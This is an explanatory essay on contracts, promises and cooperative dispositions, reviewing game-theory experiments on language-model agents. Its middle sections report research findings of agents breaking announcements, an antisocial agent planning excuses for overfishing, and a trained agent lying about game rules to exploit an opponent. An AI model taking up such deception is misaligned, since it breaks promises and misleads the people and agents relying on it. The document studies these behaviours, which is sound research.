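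People also learn different things from different penalties. Parents in Haifa learned from the fine that the consequences of lateness were mild. People took a principal's minimum as a sign of distrust, and a greedy request backed by a threat as a sign of selfishness. When a group discusses and adopts a penalty, its members can instead learn that the others intend to cooperate, which reassures anyone who would defect only for fear of cooperating alone. On this view, the same clause could strengthen or weaken cooperation depending on how the parties arrived at it.

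Finally, a penalty can crowd out only existing willingness. About 95 per cent of pick-ups in Haifa were on time before the fine, so the fine put a lot of good behaviour at risk. Most of the cooperation among the students Reuben and Suetens studied was strategic, so a contract for a similar group would put very little willingness at risk and could increase cooperation a great deal.

### Firms and AI agents

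The model of Baker and colleagues applies most easily to firms, because it is already about firms and doesn't depend on psychology. If an agreement between two AI developers would leave both well off even after cooperation broke down, it weakens their reason to cooperate on matters the agreement doesn't cover. For instance, if a contract guaranteed each company access to the other's basic safety data even after a dispute, each would lose less by withholding a sensitive finding.

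Crowding out is harder to predict in firms. A large company already employs lawyers and accountants to calculate, so a contract may not introduce any new calculation, but people inside the company still make the decisions. Tenbrunsel and Messick's scenario, in which managers decide whether to honour an industry agreement, closely resembles a pact between developers. Houser and colleagues also mention that Ernst Fehr and John List found results similar to Fehr and Rockenbach's in an experiment on the hidden costs of incentives among chief executives. An engineer who would have delayed a release because of a vague worry might stop doing so once an agreement defines the threshold for a delay, and an exit clause would specify exactly when her employer need not comply.

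A race between developers resembles the envelope game in one respect. It may occasionally offer a temptation far larger than usual, such as a release that could decide the market, and giving in could do others great harm. A partner has most reason to distrust a company that calculates when the temptation is this large. But a company's directors have duties to its owners, so they can hardly refuse to look at what a decision would cost. A developer that wants others to trust it then will probably have to rely on a penalty large enough to matter or on rules that remove its power to decide.

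Only the reasoning about payoffs applies to AI agents without new evidence. A weak penalty leaves any calculating agent, human or AI, with a reason to defect, and a better fallback gives it less to lose if cooperation breaks down. The findings about guilt, resentment and the sense that a decision has become "just business" come from studies of people. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have these reactions too, but they may also reproduce them only in words, or react to a penalty clause in some way that people don't. Experiments on people can't settle this, and neither can the finding that models with stronger reasoning tend to cooperate less, since it doesn't involve an agreement.

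Not looking also works differently for agents. The envelope game assumes that a player can't look secretly, but an agent could weigh a temptation without any pause or question that a partner would notice. However, an agent's owner can design it so that it never sees the temptation. If the program that exchanges datasets never receives the cost of cleaning a file, and partners can verify this, they have better evidence that it isn't weighing that cost than they could have about any person. This safeguard fails if the agent can work out the cost from other information, or if the owner looks at the cost and changes the agent's instructions.

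## Experiments with AI agents under contracts, mediators and promises

Researchers began testing directly how AI agents behave under agreements before language models could negotiate. Haupt and co-authors worked on formal contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Kramár and co-authors (2022) studied negotiation and honesty among artificial players of Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances they are free to betray. Researchers have to build each of these agents for a particular set of rules, which makes it hard to compare how they behave under different kinds of agreement. A language model, by contrast, can read a description of almost any rules and play by them.

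In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues gave the same language models the same dilemmas under four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. They knew of no earlier study that compared mechanisms or offered language models a mediator, though others had already tried contracts.

### How the CoopEval experiments worked

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. All date from 2024 or 2025. They were instructed to maximise their own points. The moves had neutral labels such as A0 and A1, but these didn't always disguise the game. Gemini called it a classic prisoner's dilemma in one recorded answer.

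The models faced four dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs used throughout.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only half of what she puts in.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less than it. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, until both end up at 2.
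- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another. The second player decides whether to share the returns, without knowing what the first has done.

Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the results of their last three rounds. Under the two reputation systems, players changed partners every round. One system showed only a partner's own recent record, while the other also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

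For mediators and contracts, each agent wrote a proposal, and all of them then voted to choose one. A mediator's rule stated which move it would make for the players who delegated to it, depending on how many did so. A contract set the amount each player would collect from the others, or pay to them, for making each move, and it took effect only if everyone signed. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the same as the contract described earlier, in which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount f. Here, f is the payment for cooperating minus the payment for defecting, and it must again exceed 1.

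The experiments produced more than 50,000 decisions in all. In most experiments, every combination of models played only three times, so averages over many combinations are much more reliable than the result for any one combination.

### What each mechanism achieved

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero is the average payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the average payoff when everyone cooperates.

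| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, own record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediators | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

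Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation raises the pair's total by 1, so these percentages are also the share of cooperative moves. Contracts raised this share from 10 to 84 per cent, while repetition, where nobody enforces anything, raised it to 77 per cent. Most of the overall lead of contracts over repetition comes from the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

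In the trust game, the pair earns 20 in total if the first player invests, whether the second player shares the money or keeps it all. The average payoff therefore shows how often first players trusted their partners but does not measure how often second players betrayed them.

All these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation in these games, so the differences probably reflect how well the models could use them. Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand. A contract states how the payoffs change, and with a mediator an agent has little to decide except whether to delegate. With a reputation system, an agent has to work out from a partner's history how that partner is likely to act.

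The models used reputation poorly. Under the reputation systems, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history at all. In the prisoner's dilemma where agents saw only a partner's own record, raising the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered cooperation from 54 to 32 per cent, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The agents had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct, so a different design might have done better. Tewolde cautions that the experiments compare particular versions of each mechanism and don't settle which kind is best.

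The ranking also changed in a fifth game, a stag hunt in which each player could earn at most 5. Players averaged 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 or more with either reputation system. GPT-4o and Qwen did especially badly under contracts, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated for them. If adopting safe practices is a stag hunt, as *GT-HarmBench* classifies it, developers may need reassurance about one another more than penalties.

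### The terms that the agents proposed

Contracts and mediators support cooperation only if somebody writes suitable terms. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games.

The proposed contracts were often better. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of them made contributing a player's best choice whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent did the same for cooperating. Qwen wrote the rest, which made mutual cooperation an equilibrium without making cooperation the better choice. In this game, that happens only if f is exactly 1, which leaves both players indifferent between their two moves. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83 per cent of the time and those of the other models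 50 to 67 per cent.

A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all the players then signed the winning contract even more often. The last step went wrong more often with mediators, because GPT-4o and Qwen often chose their own move when they should have delegated it to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was its best option but still chose at random, to stay unpredictable. Tewolde and colleagues think these failures explain why mediators did worse than contracts.

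Contracts also left some signatories badly off. In the public goods game, each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78 and the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.64. Every player faced the same terms, so one could gain at another's expense only if they made different moves. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average varied widely between repeats, so its typical loss is uncertain. In related theoretical work, Haupt and co-authors studied contracts that rule out inefficient equilibria but can divide the gains very unequally.

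### What happens when successful models spread

The averages above treat all six models as equally common, but in a real market people would switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this switching with a calculation called replicator dynamics. The models start with equal shares of the population. Each step multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), where the payoff is the model's average against the current mix, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

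Small differences in payoff have large effects over 1,000 steps. If one model's payoff is 0.1 higher than another's at every step, its share grows relative to the other's by about 1 per cent a step, or about 22,000-fold over the run.

This process changes the mix of models, and therefore the partners each model meets, but the models themselves do not learn. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o does worst because the others exploit its cooperation. Selection therefore removes the only model that often cooperates, and the share of the possible gain achieved falls from 7 to 2 per cent.

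When a mechanism is available, the models that do worst are those that use it badly, for instance by failing to delegate to a sound mediator. As these models disappear, the remaining ones meet partners that also use the mechanism well. The share of the possible gain they achieve then reaches 99 per cent with repetition and almost exactly 100 per cent with mediators and with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't do this analysis for reputation, because players there keep changing partners and the experiments give no fixed payoff for each pairing.

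The result for repetition is the most impressive of these because it needs no enforcer. But selection could choose only among six ready-made agents, none of them designed to exploit the others. A population that does well with these agents might still be vulnerable to a new one that learns how much defection its partners will forgive. Tewolde lists deceptive and exploitative opponents among the cases still to test.

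### Announcements that nobody enforces

CoopEval had no treatment in which agents simply stated their intentions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models act after such statements, using nine models from six companies and six one-round games for groups of three to five players. Each model was told which move it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then chose its real move in private. The experimenters had picked all the announcements, and the prompt told the model to maximise its payout.

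The models broke 56.6 per cent of the announcements. Rates ranged from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

A model could reach this rate without setting out to deceive, simply by ignoring its own announcement. Three of the games offer two moves and the other three offer six. If the experimenters assign each move equally often as the announcement and the model ignores it, the model will break half of its announcements in the two-move games and five-sixths in the six-move games, or two-thirds on average. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7 per cent at every group size. The overall figure therefore suggests that most models gave the announcement little weight.

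Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning that the nine models gave for 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine, the majority of ratings were low, meaning that the reasoning either didn't mention the announcement or didn't acknowledge departing from it. Shi and colleagues interpret this as unreflective pursuit of payoff. However, the prompt called for only brief reasoning, so the models may have noticed more than they wrote. They also had less reason to feel bound than the people in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, who had written their promises themselves.

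Many of the broken announcements harmed nobody. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses heavily unless at least one player accepts a small loss. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can withdraw and raise its payoff by 1 without making anyone else worse off. Models broke their word 73 per cent of the time when they could gain from it without reducing the group's welfare, 38 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense, and 28 per cent of the time when it would help the group but bring them no gain.

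### Broken announcements that are not defections

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own announcements in a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. The share of broken announcements ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick in another. Each model's share also varied widely between games. GPT-5.2, for example, broke 15 per cent in one game and 97 per cent in another.

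The second game was the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in value, but her share of the bill rises by only 6/5 = 1.2, so she gains 3.8 whatever the others order. But if everyone orders the expensive dish, each ends up with 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

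Groups of only GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements in this game, and all-Llama groups broke 98.4 per cent. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but defected by ordering the expensive one, and earned 2 each. The Llama agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish but cooperating by ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99.

Agents can also keep their word while defecting, by announcing that they will defect. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner's dilemma together, about 90 per cent of the agents began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2. Fewer broken announcements may therefore mean only that agents have stopped pretending to cooperate.

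In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaches followed the agent's private plan. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models broke announcements almost without noticing. But the planning prompt may itself have suggested that an agent's actions and public statements can differ, because it asked about them separately.

### Groups that mix different models

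Owners can lose heavily when their agent meets agents that treat announcements differently. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents had an average payoff of 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. These averages are consistent with the other four agents always ordering the expensive dish, and Llama ordering the cheap one about 31 per cent of the time among GPT agents and 52 per cent among Claude agents.

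Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to Llama behaving as if announcements were binding, while GPT and Claude behave as if they were cheap talk. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing all the others, lowered its average from 0.82 to 0.23 among GPT agents and from 0.02 to −0.10 among Claude agents, which fits this explanation. Llama's behaviour in all-Llama groups fits less well, because the agents there heard one another announce the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one. Part of the gap could come from a leaning towards the cheap dish. The gaps were also much smaller in the other games, where following someone else's announcement transfers less money to the announcer.

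### An experiment in which messages went with less conflict

Non-binding messages may still help players cooperate when they expect to meet again. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which two agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, and any attack ended the game. When the agents didn't know how long the game could last, 65 per cent of the 80 games without messages ended in an attack, compared with 42.5 per cent of games with public messages. When agents knew that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack, as backward induction predicts.

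What the agents wrote to each other probably did not cause the improvement. They could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, and fewer of them attacked even in the first, when almost all the attacks came. Perhaps they expected more restraint from an opponent they could talk to, or took the prompt's mention of messages as a hint that cooperation was possible.

### Perfect enforcement and selfish instructions

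CoopEval's contracts and mediators had advantages that real ones lack. The software collected every payment without charge, and no mediator could take a bribe. If some breaches had gone undetected, the contracts would have needed larger payments to deter a selfish player. The terms could also cover everything a player might do, because no game had more than four moves. The agents played for points, so the results can't show how they would behave with an owner's money or a company's future at stake.

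If agents could read each other's programs, they might not need an outside enforcer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) have evaluated language models in games where this is possible, and Tewolde and colleagues call such games a natural addition to their comparison.

The experiments on contracts and on announcements differ in their games, models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement. In a cleaner test, the CoopEval agents would write and sign the same contracts but could choose not to pay.

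The instruction to maximise points is a bigger limitation when comparing commitments with dispositions. It suits a test of whether a mechanism works for selfish agents, but models that follow it set aside any cooperative disposition they have. The agents were already trying to maximise their own points before they saw a contract, and they cooperated so rarely without a mechanism that there was almost no willingness to cooperate for a contract to crowd out.

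Some models are willing to lose in this way. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), agents could pay to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where paying lowered its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. To test whether a contract would make such an agent start calculating its own gain, researchers could leave out the instruction to maximise and introduce a penalty too small to deter a selfish player. They could then withdraw the penalty, as the day-care centres in Haifa did with their fine, and see whether the agent went back to paying.

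## Experiments on the cooperative dispositions of AI agents

### Twenty-five models with no instruction to maximise

In April 2026, Affonso described games to 25 models from seven developers and asked for their moves, to see how they would play without being told to pursue their own points. The models played 38 games. Ten of these tested cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history so far, and used neutral letters for the moves.

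Average cooperation in the ten games ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed much less from one another in games of coordination and competition.

The averages depend partly on which opponents each model played. Sixteen models, most of them inexpensive, played one another as well as fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat. The other nine, including Opus, played only fixed strategies, each once per game. How a model responded to its partner's previous move is therefore more informative than its average.

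| Cooperation rate | Average | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round nine | Round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
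| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 always cooperated in the first round, and its partners had cooperated in about 72 per cent of the rounds it could respond to. A player that opened with cooperation and then followed the two response rates in the table would cooperate 71.6 per cent of the time on average, almost exactly matching Opus's actual average. So Opus was playing something close to Tit for Tat. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, even with partners that had just cooperated, so its partners' defections can't explain its low average.

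### Reading cooperation in the last round

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may pursue cooperation for its own sake, as a terminal value, while Gemini builds a reputation as in the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues. The main doubt is still that the Claude models may cooperate simply because they don't apply backward induction.

The prompt gave Claude the total number of rounds and the current round number, so it had the information it needed to identify the last round. Sonnet 4.5 apparently used this information. Its average was close to that of the Opus models, but its cooperation fell by almost half in the last round. This makes it less likely that the Opus models couldn't tell the game was ending, though they may have ignored it. In the last round they wrote about fairness and mutual benefit, but the reasons a model writes before a move don't always reflect what produced it.

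Altruism fits the results poorly. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. A player who gives the other's payoff a weight of w will cooperate with a cooperator if 3 + 3w is more than 5, so w must exceed 2/3. She will cooperate with a defector if 5w is more than 1 + w, so w need only exceed 1/4. An altruist who returns cooperation should therefore be even more willing to cooperate with a defector. She might defect in early rounds to get a partner to cooperate later, but she would have no such reason in the last round, when Opus 4.6 still defected 43 per cent of the time.

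The remaining explanation is a readiness to return cooperation with little regard for when the game ends. Affonso's caveat partly describes such a disposition, because a party with an internalised disposition doesn't recompute its payoff in each case. The important question is whether the model would still cooperate if somebody pointed out the gain from defecting. An experimenter could ask it which move earns more in the last round, then have it choose in advance how to respond to each move the partner might make, as Reuben and Suetens did with people. If a model answered the first question correctly and still returned cooperation, failure to notice the gain would no longer be a plausible explanation.

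### How much the instructions explain

In CoopEval, current models told to maximise their own points almost always defected when no mechanism was available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the contrast. But CoopEval's basic games lasted one round, while Affonso's lasted ten. Under the same instruction to maximise, CoopEval's models cooperated 77 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when they met the same partner repeatedly. Repetition could therefore explain most of the gap.

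Comparing CoopEval's single round with Affonso's last round is fairer, since no further round follows either. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round without any instruction to maximise. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32 per cent of last rounds but almost never in CoopEval's single rounds. The instruction may explain some or all of this difference. However, a player in round ten may have nine rounds of cooperation to reciprocate, unlike a player in a one-round game.

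The models' written reasoning is some evidence that the instruction matters. Tewolde and colleagues found almost no mention of trust or the group's welfare in the one-round games, whereas in Affonso's games the Claude models referred to fairness two to three times as often as other developers' models. Affonso planned to vary the goal stated in the prompt but didn't do so at scale. Without that comparison, an owner who tells an agent to get the best possible deal can't assume it will cooperate as it did in tests where it had no such instruction.

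### Changes between versions

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Part of this drop reflects model size, since Nanos are smaller than Minis. But cooperation also fell among models of the same size, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent over three generations of Minis and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent over two generations of Nanos. OpenAI's larger models showed no steady trend, with 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1, 23.0 for GPT-5.3 and 48.4 for GPT-5.4.

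Google's Flash models moved the other way, rising from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Its larger Pro model, however, fell from 56.2 per cent in version 3 to 35.7 per cent in version 3.1. All these developers have since released newer models, so the figures are better evidence of how much versions can differ than of how current models behave.

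The reported rates imply that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would see its agent's defection rate rise from about 50 to 94 per cent. This is less than double, so Affonso is mistaken in warning that the agent would defect 33 times more often. Two such agents playing each other would still lose almost all of what they had gained by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, two players who each cooperate independently with probability c earn 1 + c each on average, so each agent's average payoff would fall from 1.50 to 1.06.

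### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Li and Shirado found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors found a similar pattern in a repeated public goods game, where reasoning models tended to free-ride, keeping their own money while sharing in what others contributed.

In Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, however, two newer models, Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, defected as consistently as the reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, including those that answer directly, on reasoning that earlier models wrote. Affonso's figures also suggest that reasoning before answering makes little difference in itself. Turning it on lowered average cooperation from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent for Gemini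 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3, at 36.6 against 31.0 per cent.

Better reasoning should help a model work out which action benefits it most. In a one-round dilemma that is defection, but with a contract or a lasting partner it is often cooperation. The free-riding in the repeated public goods game shows that models don't always find the cooperative solution even where one exists. If reasoning mainly removes cooperation that depended on the model failing to notice it could gain by defecting, its owner loses something useful, but not a disposition that would have held under temptation.

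### What post-training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be useful, a stage known as post-training. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 checkpoints, or saved versions, from seven families of models. Each family had a base checkpoint, one trained on demonstrations of good answers, and one then trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. The prompts stated a 99 per cent chance of another round and a goal of earning as much as possible in the long run.

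| Stage of training | Change in cooperation when forty rounds are visible instead of two | Families in which cooperation fell | Cooperation in a donation game with forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 | 54% |
| After demonstrations | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 | 14% |
| After preferences or rewards | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 | 10% |

The changes are averages over six games, including the donation game, in which each of three players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. Most of the extra decline after post-training had already appeared once models had learned from demonstrations. The further difference between the two later stages was small enough to be due to chance.

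Liu and colleagues suggest that one defection may lead to more. A model stops cooperating after its partner defects, the partner sees this and does the same, and neither readily starts cooperating again. A forty-round record would make this worse because it would still show an old defection long after a two-round record had dropped it.

In the donation game, the difference between stages is much larger than the effect of a longer history. The base models may not have had a cooperative disposition for post-training to destroy. They cooperated about 54 per cent of the time whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or 1.1 times, much as they would if they were choosing almost at random between two moves. In other games the base models looked less random, and two of them cooperated 6 to 8 points less when they saw more history.

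Liu and colleagues also gave models identical records and changed only what the prompt said about the future. In a public goods game, the models contributed 73.7 per cent of the time when the prompt said the round was the last, and 73.2 per cent when it said another round was very likely. A player in the last round always earns more by contributing nothing, so the ending seems to have had little effect on these small models. This is a reason to be cautious about last-round cooperation in larger models too. The effect was larger in a game about a shared resource. The prospect of further rounds increased restraint by 6 points for base models and by 25 points after the final stage of training, so post-training seems to have made cooperation more strategic in that game.

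A test of single decisions can miss all this. In a one-round public goods game, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 points more than models trained only on demonstrations, but in repeated play they contributed slightly less. Post-training also does not necessarily reduce cooperation at every stage. In one family with seven checkpoints, a late round of instruction-following training raised it again. All the models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than leading commercial models have.

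### Training agents to reciprocate

Developers could try to train a cooperative disposition. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first used ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own results. Agents from several model families all became greedy in three games, even though some had started out more cooperative.

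The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is the amount by which it turns out better than expected, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Leaving aside the discounting of distant rounds, Advantage Alignment replaces an agent's own advantage A with

A + βRB,

where B is the other agent's advantage, R is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. If things have been going well for the agent, R is positive and training reinforces actions that also help the other side. If things have been going badly, R is negative and training discourages such actions. Agents learn to return good treatment and to punish bad.

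In one of the games, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and each agent learns only part of the information that determines who values the coins more. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both always demand everything, they split the coins and average 27.5 each per round, whereas they average 50 each if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

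| How the agent learned | Payoff with its own kind | Payoff against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| From the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents that learned from the sum of both rewards cooperate almost perfectly with one another, but a greedy agent among them earns slightly more than they do. Among Advantage Alignment agents, a greedy agent earns 30.0 while they earn 41.6 with each other. If agents meet at random and a share r of them learned by Advantage Alignment, these do better than the greedy ones when

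41.6r + 26.2(1 − r) > 30.0r + 27.5(1 − r),

which holds for any r above about 0.1. The payoffs varied a good deal between training runs, so this threshold is only a rough guide. It is still far more encouraging than the position of a constrained maximiser who often misjudges people, because these agents can respond to what their partners do over several rounds.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit a fixed opponent. The agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to take more than its share of the coins. It sometimes did this by claiming that scissors beat rock in the game of rock-paper-scissors that decided who valued the coins more. The agent trained against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate.

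In a second game of dividing goods, the trained agents took advantage of players who always cooperated, earning 134 while those players earned 103. This resembles the disposition that threatened Gauthier's argument, which is to cooperate with players who would retaliate and take advantage of those who would not. Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs on Qwen 2.5 ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3, broke down. During training, the method also requires information about how well the other agent is doing by its own standards, which a competitor may not want to reveal.

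### Dispositions that change as a side effect

Training unrelated to games can also change how an agent cooperates. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit them in another, while the tasks and settings stayed the same.

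Five agents shared a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had caught and discussed what to do next. The remaining fish doubled between months, up to a limit of 100 tons. The stock therefore returned to 100 tons if each agent caught 10. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own long-term income.

| Group of five | Runs in which the fishery lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
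|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Prosocial documents only | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Antisocial documents only | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

The prosocial groups did much better than the antisocial ones but worse than groups of the original model, so training on text about kind users didn't make agents better at managing a shared resource. The training sometimes damaged the agents' ability to answer in the required format, and another round of training only partly fixed this, so some of the failures may reflect lost competence.

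A single antisocial agent was enough to ruin a stable group. It caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the other four caught 10 each. That leaves 36.7 tons, which double to 73.4. If all five then kept to 10 tons, the remaining 23.4 tons would double to 46.8, too little for another month at the same limit. One month of overfishing therefore causes the fish stock to collapse unless the group quickly agrees on a lower limit, and the antisocial agent made such agreements ineffective. After it promised a limit, its next catch exceeded that limit 82 per cent of the time. In one run it planned its excuse before it fished. The others could object but could not impose fines.

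The prosocial models also had a weakness. In a trust game, they sent an average of $4.30 out of $10 to a person whose record showed that he had kept nearly everything in his last ten exchanges. The antisocial models sent him 8 cents, but they sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back, so their training had made them distrust people in particular.

Kumar and colleagues found that models' beliefs about users shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1 per cent of the training text. The effects on behaviour were less regular, and some differed when the researchers repeated the work with an Olmo model. The original version of that model let the fishery collapse about half the time. Still, a developer could unintentionally change how its agents treat strangers by training them on published accounts of how people misuse AI.

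### Cooperation between models that resemble each other

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models cooperate more readily with agents they believe are like themselves. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, switching between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-4o randomised between cooperating and defecting at every level of similarity, and its cooperation rate rose only slowly as similarity increased.

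The switching point is roughly the one that evidential reasoning implies. If a model treats the score s as the probability that the other agent will make the same choice, its expected payoff with the payoffs used here is 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) from defecting, so cooperating is better when s is above 3/4. On the earlier definition, in which b is the chance that the other agent would follow a change of strategy, the threshold is 1/2. The experiment doesn't show which calculation the models made, if they made either.

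This kind of cooperation doesn't require a contract or the prospect of future interaction, but it does require a trustworthy similarity score. In the experiment, the models accepted the score they were given. In a market, an exploitative agent would benefit if its partner saw a high score, so the owner of an honest agent would need some way to check it. Similarity also helped much less when there were more than two players.

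### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish documents that describe the character they want a model to have. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to deceive anyone it deals with, and rules out even white lies. Under the constitution, a Claude agent that negotiates for a user should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, may be wary of hostile ones, and should not join other AIs in unsafe conduct, even copies of itself. In its Model Spec, a guide to model behaviour, OpenAI also tells models not to mislead users and, by default, to treat instructions found in web pages or other tool outputs as information without authority.

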